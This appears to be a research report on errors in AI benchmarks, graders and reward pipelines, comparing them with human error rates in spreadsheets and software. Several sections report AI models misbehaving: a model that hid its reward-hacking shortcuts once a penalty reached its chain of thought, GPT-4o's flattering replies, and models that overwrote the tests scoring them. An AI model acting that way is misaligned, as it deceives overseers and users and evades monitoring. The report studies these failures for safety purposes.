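| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 questions | About 26%, plus unsettled cases |
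| Omni-MATH | All 4,428 problems, but not the answers in the key | 5.6% unsolvable or uncheckable |

These rates are similar to those in the optimization problem sets, where at least 15 percent of the items were faulty in six sets out of seven. They are probably not typical of benchmarks, because people audit a benchmark when it looks wrong and publish the result when they find many errors. Zhu and colleagues avoided some of this selection bias by choosing benchmarks for their popularity and range, and still found faulty grading in seven of ten. However, a benchmark can fail one item on a checklist and still grade most of its tasks correctly.

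The way auditors choose items within a benchmark matters even more, because faulty items make up a larger share of the questions a strong AI system fails than of the whole benchmark. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A system that can solve half of the sound questions will fail 475 of those and all 50 faulty ones, so errors in the key account for about 10 percent of its failures. A better system that solves 95 percent of the sound questions will fail only about 48 of them, so the same 50 faulty questions make up more than half of its failures. Something like this must have happened with SWE-bench Verified, where 59 percent of the tasks that were difficult for o3 were flawed, compared with a known rate of 16 percent for the whole set.

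Hard questions may also contain more errors because fewer people can check them, but the evidence is mixed. Judges disagreed more about the harder problems in Omni-MATH, but FrontierMath's research-level problems were no worse than the rest. All of these benchmarks are difficult by ordinary standards, so they can't show how common errors are in simple exercises.

### False rejects and false accepts

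The audits in the table found mostly false rejects. This is expected with an answer key, because an answer matches a wrong entry only if the solver makes the same mistake as the key's author. Besiroglu and colleagues designed FrontierMath's answers so that nobody would have more than a 1 percent chance of guessing one.

For software tests, the imbalance may come partly from where people look. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study that searched for incorrect repairs among those that passed, and found them for 5.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about 26 tasks. OpenAI found problems with 82 tasks by studying failures. The two searches differed too much to show which error is more common, and a system trained to pass the tests might find gaps in the tests for many more tasks.

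In METR's study, maintainers looked at 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a good repair. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's study. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 19 percent. The studies also measured different things, since OpenAI counted tests that would reject some correct repairs, while METR counted correct repairs that the tests had actually rejected. If an AI system writes a bad repair for a task with an unfair test, the repair deserves to fail, so the unfair test does no harm until a system is good enough to write a correct one.

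As AI systems improve, false rejects become easier to notice, but false accepts usually don't. A developer who sees an excellent system fail the same task 64 times has a reason to read the test, whereas a pass rarely prompts anyone to check. Researchers found most of the false accepts described here by deliberately looking for them, either by running an agent that did nothing or by having a maintainer read the code.

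## Errors found in reward functions and training pipelines

The reward function used to train an AI system may combine a grader's score with other terms, and the pipeline has to send the right material to the grader and match each score to the right attempt. Errors in these parts are harder to study than errors in benchmarks because companies keep most of their training code private.

The evidence comes from reviews of published reward functions and from developers' disclosures of mistakes in their own training runs. In the reviews, researchers counted the flawed functions in a defined set, which gives an error rate for that set. The disclosures describe what went wrong and sometimes how it was discovered, but not how much similar code was correct.

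### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. They took every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues and added some from respected venues in autonomous driving, for a total of 19. They chose ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for details, because only one of the ten papers described its training problem in full. They then applied eight simple checks, six of which produced counts or a specific finding:

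| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Does a drive that ends in a crash score higher than staying parked? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Would the reward accept driving less safe than a drunk teenager's? | Yes in 9 of 9 |
| Did a trained system learn to exploit a loophole? | One mild case |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 cases where they described the process |
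| Did the paper leave out part of the training problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

Giving a car points for how it drives is called reward shaping. Designers do it to speed up learning, since a car that earns points only on arrival gets very little guidance along the way. The reward functions in the 13 papers gave points for habits such as staying near the middle of the lane, or took points away for changing lanes. These habits are sensible, but a car that loses points for changing lanes is also penalized for changing lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The mild loophole in the table came from a racing game, where the cars kept to the center of the track instead of taking the fastest line because the reward favored staying in the center.

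Designers can add shaping rewards without changing which behavior scores best overall. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight mentioned a guarantee that the best behavior would stay the same. Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgment, though, because the papers rarely stated their true objective.

The crash results depend less on judgment. Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could evaluate gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked. Suppose a car earns up to 100 points, in proportion to how much of its trip it completes, and loses 20 points for a collision. If it crashes halfway, it gets 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car gets none.

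A bigger penalty puts the two outcomes in the right order but may still be far too small. With a penalty of 950 points, a crash halfway through a trip scores −900. A car that completes nine trips for every crash then earns 9 × 100 − 900 = 0, the same as a parked car. That car covers 95 kilometers per crash, so driving scores higher than staying parked for any car that crashes less often. To raise the threshold to 100,000 kilometers per crash, the designer would need a penalty of a million points, or 10,000 times the reward for a whole trip, which few people would choose by intuition.

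Knox and colleagues calculated the threshold for each of the nine reward functions and compared it with estimated crash rates for human drivers. Even the strictest threshold allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The teenagers' rate is a rough estimate, but the gap is large enough to leave plenty of room for error.

One defense of small penalties is that a car that loses a million points in its first collision may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest defining the true penalty separately and raising the training penalty toward it as the car improves. It would also be unfair to judge all nine papers by the standards for public roads, since one was about the racing game.

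These flaws are mostly formulation errors. The code presumably subtracted the penalty its designers had chosen, but they had not worked out what crash rate that penalty implied. Adding up the points for a crash and for a parked car takes a few minutes, and is the kind of arithmetic Brown and Rosenthal recommend for optimization models.

Seven out of nine is a high rate, but the sample is very small. Even if the nine had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. The nine also came from research projects published by 2021, and nobody was about to deploy these cars on the road. The study is better evidence about how researchers wrote rewards at the time than about the training code of a large company today.

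### Tuning a reward until it works

The eight research teams that described their methods all started with a rough reward, watched what the system learned, and adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. This probably explains why Knox and colleagues found so few blatant loopholes, since a designer who saw the car circling to collect points would have changed the reward.

The method is less good at finding flaws that don't show up during tuning. Designers typically test candidate rewards in short training runs with one learning algorithm, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final system for longer. A reward that works in the short runs may fail in the long one, much as the flawed traffic reward worked until Pan and colleagues trained larger models on it. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of this practice. Booth, Knox and others then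 studied it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and attributed badly designed rewards to this kind of overfitting and to invalid task specifications.

Knox and colleagues also found no established way to measure how closely a reward matches what people want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares the reward function's ranking of behaviors with a person's. It could mislead a designer whose stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

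### A flipped sign

In 2019 a team at OpenAI was training a language model to continue a piece of text in a way that people would rate highly. Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug in this work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The reward had two parts. One was a predicted human rating, r. The other was a penalty, βK, where K measures how far the model's writing has moved away from that of the original model and β sets how much this matters. The penalty keeps the text fluent. The intended reward was:

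r − βK

The language model was trained to maximize r − βK, where r is a reward based on human ratings and βK is a penalty for moving away from ordinary English. While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, because reversing the whole expression gives −r + βK, which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary English. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which apparently made the expression −r − βK. Training then favored the text that people would rate lowest, while the penalty still kept it fluent.

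The human raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. The raters may well have noticed sooner, but they had no way to stop the training.

This mechanical error was easy to recognize because it affected the main term of the reward and the result was extreme. A flipped sign on a small bonus for brevity would have made the answers a little longer, and a developer might have blamed the data for the extra length.

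### Written reasoning that reached the reward

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text to catch systems that exploit flaws in their tasks. OpenAI considers this monitoring promising because people can't practically check 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more capable programmer. But if the reward also depends on the reasoning, a system that writes "I'll edit the test" may lose points for saying so, and training will teach it to leave that sentence out. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the reward, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed cases where the reasoning affected it.

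Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model used words associated with reward hacking 61 percent less often, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of its shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

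If shortcuts increased by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number the model didn't mention rose from roughly 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The model's use of hacking vocabulary fell much more steeply, so it probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Someone tracking only the vocabulary would have concluded that the penalty was working very well.

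Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

Anthropic's errors lasted longer and affected models that it released. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control, collects three cases from the company's own reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the most recent case, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8 percent of the training episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not notice for a long time, and the same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and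 Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage quoted by a reader of the post, the error was confined to office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

A separate technical error had also exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. It affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, but most were near the end of training, where they may have had more influence. The remaining case, in the older Claude Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to keep the reasoning out of the reward. If so, it is hard to call this an implementation error, because there was no settled intention for the code to depart from.

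Redwood thinks that someone who examined 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have found the error that affected 8 percent of episodes. The chance that 100 random episodes include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. For an error in 0.01 percent of episodes, the chance is only 1 percent, and a reviewer would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The reviewer also has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be in the inputs, because otherwise all 100 samples could look normal.

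How the error arose is less certain. Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that each could make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. Redwood also points out that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning to argue that its models were safe, and that it may take more care with the parts of its safety work that matter more to it.

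The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI then disclosed that it had also accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models. It investigated whether this had made their reasoning less useful for monitoring, and concluded that any effect was unlikely to be substantial. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a Redwood researcher broadly agreed, estimating that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have added about using those models.

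Training pipelines can go wrong in many ways, and three companies may have reported the same mistake partly because it is unusually easy to define. "Don't show the reasoning to the grader" is a short rule, and anyone who looks at the grader's input can see whether the code follows it. A reward that slightly overvalues long answers breaks no such rule, so developers are less likely to identify it as an error and report it, even if it is more common.

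### When people reward the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

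An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering reply 6, while users give the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 9. The developer adds the users' ratings to the reward with a weight of 0.3:

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 |

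The frank reply still scores higher, so the change seems safe. If a second change also adds 0.3, it will seem equally safe when tested alone. But with both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, so training favors it.

A code review would have found no error in either change, because the program rewarded replies that users liked, as planned. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but to find the conflict, someone had to compare the Spec with the trained model's behavior.

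OpenAI's tests did not include that comparison. The checks it required before a launch did not cover sycophancy, and its other automated tests generally looked good. It also tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Only some expert testers gave a warning, saying that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good results and released the update.

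The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained publicly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In its later, more cautious account, it gave only an early assessment of each change's role, so the thumbs-up signal may not have been the main cause.

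Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem in the project where the sign was flipped. They used human ratings to train a model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy, and 98 percent of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article. Raters even preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary in 89 percent of comparisons.

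The raters had instructions to mark down inaccuracy and repetition, but none to mark down copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary matched the article's wording, because this was quick. They concluded that the raters had not been judging the kind of quality the model was meant to learn.

Copying does have an advantage in accuracy. In a small check, 29 of 30 copied news summaries were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model that was trained on human-written summaries and paraphrased more. A newspaper that wanted safe summaries might have been satisfied with copying. This case is therefore harder to classify than the flipped sign, which nobody could have defended, and is closer to what Panko and Halverson call a Cassandra error.

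### Bugs that raise no error message

Most of the implementation errors described above were silent, meaning that the program kept running and reported no errors. Such bugs are particularly hard to notice in training, because a system can keep improving while its reward is partly wrong.

Suppose a bug in the pipeline gives 30 percent of attempts the score of another attempt chosen at random. Correct attempts should score 1 and wrong ones 0, and the system currently gets half of its attempts right. With the bug, a correct attempt scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average, and a wrong one scores 0.15. Training still pushes the system in the right direction, but 70 percent as strongly as it should. The overall average is 0.5, the same as it would be without the bug.

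The developer therefore sees a believable average and a system that is improving. The only symptom is that the system improves more slowly than it could have, and nobody knows how fast a new model should improve. AXA Rosenberg similarly could not say what its portfolios should have earned.

Bugs of this kind lower quality without giving the system a different goal. Scores that are wrong in a consistent pattern, such as those from a grader that always rejects one kind of right answer, can change what the system learns and still go unnoticed. If the pipeline recorded the scores of very long answers as zero, the system would learn to keep its answers short, and the developer might welcome this. Redwood makes the related point that, in training generally, the pressure on a system to look good can make many problems hard to notice, even though they still affect its behavior.

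Errors in data can be just as hard to notice. Ziegler and colleagues collected human ratings while the model was training and fed them straight into the reward. By the time they identified a careless rater, the system had sometimes already learned from that person's ratings. They often discovered that the ratings had worsened only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after. They contrast this with collecting ratings in batches, which leaves time to check each batch before the system learns from it.

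The same system also had bugs that were easier to notice. It gathered ratings, trained the reward model and trained the language model at the same time, so a bug in one part would break the whole process. Fixing these bugs took time, but the team at least knew they were there. A list of the bugs that developers remember will therefore contain many of this sort and few that only made a model slightly worse.

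### How many errors out of how many

The disclosed incidents cannot be converted into an error rate because the companies have not published how many reward functions or training tasks they built, how many they checked, or how carefully they checked them. If a developer has 2,000 training tasks and reports errors in ten, the error rate could be as low as 0.5 percent. But if it checked only 100 tasks, the rate among those is 10 percent, and there may be many more errors in the other 1,900.

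The 8 percent that Anthropic reported is the share of episodes affected, not the share of code that was wrong, so it doesn't fill this gap. A single mistake in shared code might account for all of those episodes. The Tuck group counted both the cells with errors and the separate errors behind them, but nobody has published equivalent counts for a training pipeline.

The disclosures do not show which company makes the most mistakes. An error becomes public only if the developer finds it and decides to report it, so a company that checks thoroughly and reports openly will seem more careless than one that does neither. Redwood criticized Anthropic's processes but was glad that the company had reported the errors in enough detail for outsiders to examine them.

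The incidents show that errors in rewards and training pipelines occur at leading companies and can get past their checks, in one case while the company trained three models. They can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because they are equally consistent with an error in one reward function in ten and in one in a thousand.

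## What the record predicts about undetected errors in AI objectives

Research on human error offers an indirect way to estimate how many training objectives contain errors, through an argument in five steps:

1. People make errors in roughly 1 to 5 percent of the steps that take some thought, whatever they are building.
2. Reward functions, graders and training pipelines are made of such steps.
3. Review leaves a substantial share of the errors in place.
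4. So many training objectives in use contain implementation errors that nobody has found.
5. Some of these errors matter, because training searches for whatever scores well.

### A grader with 60 decisions

Suppose that writing a grader takes 60 separate decisions, such as how much rounding to allow and what to do when a program runs out of time. The author gets 2 percent of them wrong, and one reviewer finds 60 percent of the errors. The chance that any one decision is still wrong after the review is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.008. If errors are independent, the chance that the grader still contains at least one is:

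1 − 0.992⁶⁰ ≈ 38%

The answer moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Chance of a remaining error |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 20 decisions | 15% |
| 200 decisions | 80% |
| 1% error rate | 21% |
| 5% error rate | 70% |
| Reviewer finds 90% of errors | 11% |
| Reviewer finds 20% of errors | 62% |
| 20 decisions, 1% error rate, 90% found | 2% |
| 200 decisions, 5% error rate, 20% found | More than 99% |

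None of these inputs is absurd, so the calculation can't establish whether faulty graders are rare or nearly universal. But even if only 2 percent were faulty, a developer with 2,000 separately written graders would have about 40 faulty ones, so it is safer to say that many graders are faulty than that most are.

The 38 percent figure is close to the share of faulty problems in FrontierMath and not far above the rate in SWE-bench Pro. The similarity proves little, because the choice of 60 decisions was arbitrary. The result would have been 21 percent with 30 decisions and 62 percent with 120. The calculation also leaves out formulation errors, which made up many of the faults in coding benchmarks. A proper test, which nobody seems to have done, would count the decisions in a sample of graders, predict the share of graders with errors, and only then audit the graders.

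### Able engineers and careful companies

Panko doubts that experience can bring error rates far below 1 percent, which is a reason to doubt that AI companies can reach such rates by hiring very able engineers. In the research Panko reviews, error rates fall while people learn a task but barely improve after about six months. They can also rise when work is too easy. One set of estimates doubles the error rate under very low stress, which may be relevant to someone writing their hundredth similar grader.

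Error rates do differ between organizations, though. The organization whose five spreadsheets had no confirmed errors was a small consulting company with highly educated staff, and Powell and colleagues called its spreadsheets "works of art". A careful AI company might do as well. But good people and good practice in one office evidently don't guarantee the same in another. A second consulting company had errors in all five of its spreadsheets, and another organization supplied two spreadsheets with no errors, one with 22 and one with 44.

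Such differences also concentrate errors in fewer graders. If half of all authors made all the errors, the 38 percent in the example would fall to 31 percent.

### Short code and shared code

A reward can be wrong even when it is a single line that compares an answer with a key, which leaves little room for 60 decisions. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes brief, realistic mistakes in graders, such as accepting the first number in a response or treating printed text as proof that a program works. In controlled experiments, simple search reliably found wrong answers that such graders reward. A one-line reward also depends on its answer key, and any entry in the key could be wrong.

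Developers also reuse grading code, and a popular library probably has fewer errors than new code because many users can report its bugs. But each developer still has to choose the settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic graders used for training. In one of these studies, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of correct math answers that had been rewritten in equivalent forms. The same study found a checker that accepted an answer off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Like a mistake in a copied spreadsheet formula, an error of this kind affects every objective that uses the code.

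### What testing and training reveal

Software engineers test their work much more than spreadsheet users do. Panko reports that 0.1 to 0.3 percent of lines are still faulty after professional testing. At that rate, a 60-line grader would have only a 6 to 16 percent chance of containing an error. This is a serious objection to the figure of 38 percent, although nobody outside the companies knows whether they test graders that heavily.

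Graders are also unusually hard to test, because they have to score correctly whatever an AI system submits. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that ran correct and incorrect solutions through benchmarks' official graders. In the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted an incorrect solution or rejected a correct one.

Training also provides feedback that a budget does not. A training run produces thousands of scored answers, so a developer can see when something has gone badly wrong, as OpenAI did with the flipped sign. Milder errors are harder to see. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the reward on 40 percent of the questions. The model's final score on a math test was 72 percent, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct, so a developer who saw only the lower score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

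The reward can also be misleading. In another run, researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Within about 260 training steps, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80 to 48 percent, while the model's reward kept rising.

### Which errors training makes worse

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grader's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the AI system can learn to trigger them. In one set of arithmetic experiments, a model trained with a correct grader solved 85.6 percent of the problems. When researchers planted a flaw in the grader that the model could trigger with the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because the model did not learn to exploit it.

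Natural errors can also be harmless. The tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, let some wrong programs pass. In one study, these errors raised the reward during training by about eight points but barely changed the model's accuracy on other problems. That result may not hold for other tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that developers still train on MBPP without checking whether its tests are adequate.

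These findings support the claim that some errors matter, but not that most do. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### When AI writes the model or the code

AI systems now write much of the code, and the human error rates may not apply to them. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems make mistakes in comparable work.

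*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 AI agents on building financial spreadsheets from scratch. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the best agent answered every question correctly 59 percent of the time. The spreadsheets are large, and the hardest would take a person an estimated 33 hours, so even a low error rate can produce many faulty ones. If a typical task involved 100 decisions, an agent would need to get only about 0.5 percent of them wrong to fail 41 percent of the time. Nobody counted the decisions, so this is only an illustration.

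The study had no human comparison, but *FrontierFinance* (2026) included one. Experts gave financial models built by people an average score of 77.2 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for those built by GPT-5.4 and 61.8 percent for those built by Claude Opus 4.6. Both AI models are now several versions old.

For ordinary software, the gap in quality between AI-written and human-written code seems small. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found evidence against the idea that AI-written changes generally introduce more defects than human ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 proposed changes to public projects and found that, on several measures, quality differed more between AI agents than between agents and people. Programmers may give agents easier jobs, which would make the agents look better than they are. Even so, the human error rates are a reasonable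 first guess for AI-written code.

AI-written graders have done worse in the one direct measurement that Gupta and Joshi report. When language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9 percent of the new tests rejected a known correct solution. A developer can catch that fault by running the tests on the known solution. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined artificial websites for training agents. Before repair, 12.4 percent of the tasks had passed as feasible but were impossible. Automated checking and repair reduced this to 2.3 percent.

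The kinds of error are changing as well. Poeltl and colleagues attribute 44 percent of the faulty spreadsheets to misread instructions and 28 percent to poor professional judgment. One agent, for example, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Only 11 percent came from building the model incorrectly after understanding the task. Among the strongest agents, misreading and poor judgment caused 85 percent of failures, compared with 52 percent among the weaker ones.

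These misreadings fall between the two kinds of objective error. The spreadsheet computes what the agent intended but not what the person asked for, so a reviewer who compares the formulas with the agent's summary will find that they agree. The agents' built-in checks often had the same weakness. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average.

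### Errors that writer and reviewer share

The 38 percent calculation assumes that the reviewer has a 60 percent chance of finding each error. AI reviewers can do better on average. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on bugs that people had found in public software. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs overall, but only 64.2 percent of those that human reviewers had missed before the code was accepted. Most training code is private, and performance fell by as much as 25.5 percent on a company's private code, partly because more of those bugs depended on knowledge of the whole project.

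Spreadsheet results vary more. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) reports that 20 AI models each found between 33 and 100 percent of the 12 errors planted in a small spreadsheet.

Averages like these can hide errors that both the writer and the reviewer are prone to make. Software engineers met this problem long before AI wrote code, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer most versions give. This works well if the versions fail independently, but Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that they often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with the same training or reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way.

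In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by twelve language models fail independently. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to only 0.91. This was 44 percent of the gain they would have expected if failures were independent, and the share dropped below 30 percent when one model had written all the programs.

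AI judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts n judges with an average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Better models may still leave errors in AI objectives undetected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

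A second review helps less when both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose two reviewers each find 60 percent of the errors in the 60-decision grader. If what one misses is independent of what the other misses, the second review lowers the chance that any error remains from 38 to 17 percent. Now suppose that a quarter of the errors are misreadings that neither reviewer can see, and that each finds 80 percent of the rest. Each still finds 60 percent overall, but the second review lowers the chance only to 29 percent.

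A model can still find some of its own mistakes. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had models review solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. GPT-5.5 corrected 21 of its own 33 wrong programs but broke six correct ones. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected three of its ten wrong programs and broke three correct ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it corrected three and broke 13. The calculation leaves out errors that a review adds.

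Using a different model as a reviewer may help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another caught 56.7 percent. The second model may have just been a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the second model.

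Shared errors break the independence assumption, which makes the calculation too optimistic about repeated review of AI-written graders. They also cluster. If one model writes 2,000 graders, it may misread the same instruction in hundreds of them or in none, so an average error rate would be a poor forecast for any one company.

### Predictions beyond the headline rate

Because nobody has measured the overall rate, it is worth testing the argument on more specific predictions.

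If reviewers rarely notice what is missing, many of the surviving errors should be omissions. Audits of graders support this prediction. *Veritas* reports that in DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, 36 of 106 graders still gave full marks to a correct solution after the auditors removed part of it. Another grader scored a list of genes without deducting points for wrong ones. The auditors were looking for this kind of gap, so the figures don't measure the share of all grading errors that are omissions. The prediction remains untested for other parts of a reward function.

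The spreadsheet audits also suggest that AI objectives will contain many harmless errors and a few very damaging ones. Errors in training experiments varied this widely, from leaky tests that changed almost nothing to a single keyword that ruined a model. But researchers chose many of those errors, and no one has tested how severity is distributed among the errors in a company's real objectives.

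Error rates should differ widely between teams. They did among the people who build optimization problem sets, where the share of faulty items ranged from 8 to 54 percent. The prediction is untested for AI companies, which do not publish comparable audits.

The record suggests that errors in AI objectives will often be discovered late. Reported cases fit this prediction, including the error that exposed written reasoning to the reward in three Claude models. Defects in ordinary software also often go unnoticed for months. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 212 changes to public projects that passed review and later proved defective. Half of the repairs came more than 88 days after the change, and one took 1,215 days. The sample leaves out defects that nobody has found. Obvious errors are an exception, since OpenAI noticed both the flipped sign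 and ChatGPT's flattery within days.

Patel and colleagues then gave the original tasks to eleven AI models. Among the solutions that did what the task asked, only about a quarter avoided the defect that the human programmer had introduced. This shows that AI often repeats human oversights, but it does not show that AI is worse than people, because the researchers chose tasks where a person had already failed. When the researchers described the defects to five of the models, those models could fix 91 percent of them.

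The prediction that harder benchmark problems contain more errors has failed so far. It is based on the studies that Panko and Ordway cite, in which difficult programs have at least twice the error rate of simple ones. In FrontierMath, the research-level problems were no more faulty than the rest, but this is a single benchmark, and its authors may have taken more care with the hardest problems.

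### What the record cannot predict

The record contains no estimate of how often people choose the wrong thing to reward, so the chance of an implementation error is only a lower bound on the chance that an objective is misspecified in some way.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave AI auditors 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. One auditor identified 30 percent of them as faulty in eight readings. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57, and two AI raters judged that for 44 of those, the written specification did not settle what the program should do. A reviewer cannot determine the right behavior from a specification that leaves it open, so someone has to decide what they want the program to do.

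The record also cannot be used to predict whether a flawed objective will produce a dangerous system. That depends on what the system learns from the flaw, which can vary between systems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the tests that scored them. Researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two models began to cheat heavily and their real performance collapsed, while the other four cheated little or not at all. A developer who knew only that the tests had a flaw could not have predicted which models would exploit it, or whether those models would also behave badly outside the tests. A system can also be dangerous when the code for its reward is correct, if the reward leaves out something important or the system learns a goal its developers did not intend.

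## Which review practices caught errors

Experts recommend many ways to check a spreadsheet, from reading every formula to typing in extreme values, but few researchers have compared them. Powell and colleagues wrote in 2008 that, after 25 years of spreadsheet use, nobody could say which methods worked best for which kinds of spreadsheet. Most existing comparisons are small, and many used students, but they give some idea of what each practice finds and misses.

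### Adding reviewers

In Panko's experiment with a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, students working alone found 63 percent of the errors. Panko then had the same 60 students review the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, and the groups found 83 percent. The additional errors they found were mostly the ones that individuals had missed most often.

If the students had missed errors independently, all three members of a group would have missed a given error only 0.37³, or 5 percent, of the time, and the groups would have found 95 percent of the errors. They found fewer because people tend to miss the same errors. In Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment with software reviewers, individuals found 23 percent of the planted errors and teams of three found 44 percent, also less than the 54 percent expected if misses were independent.

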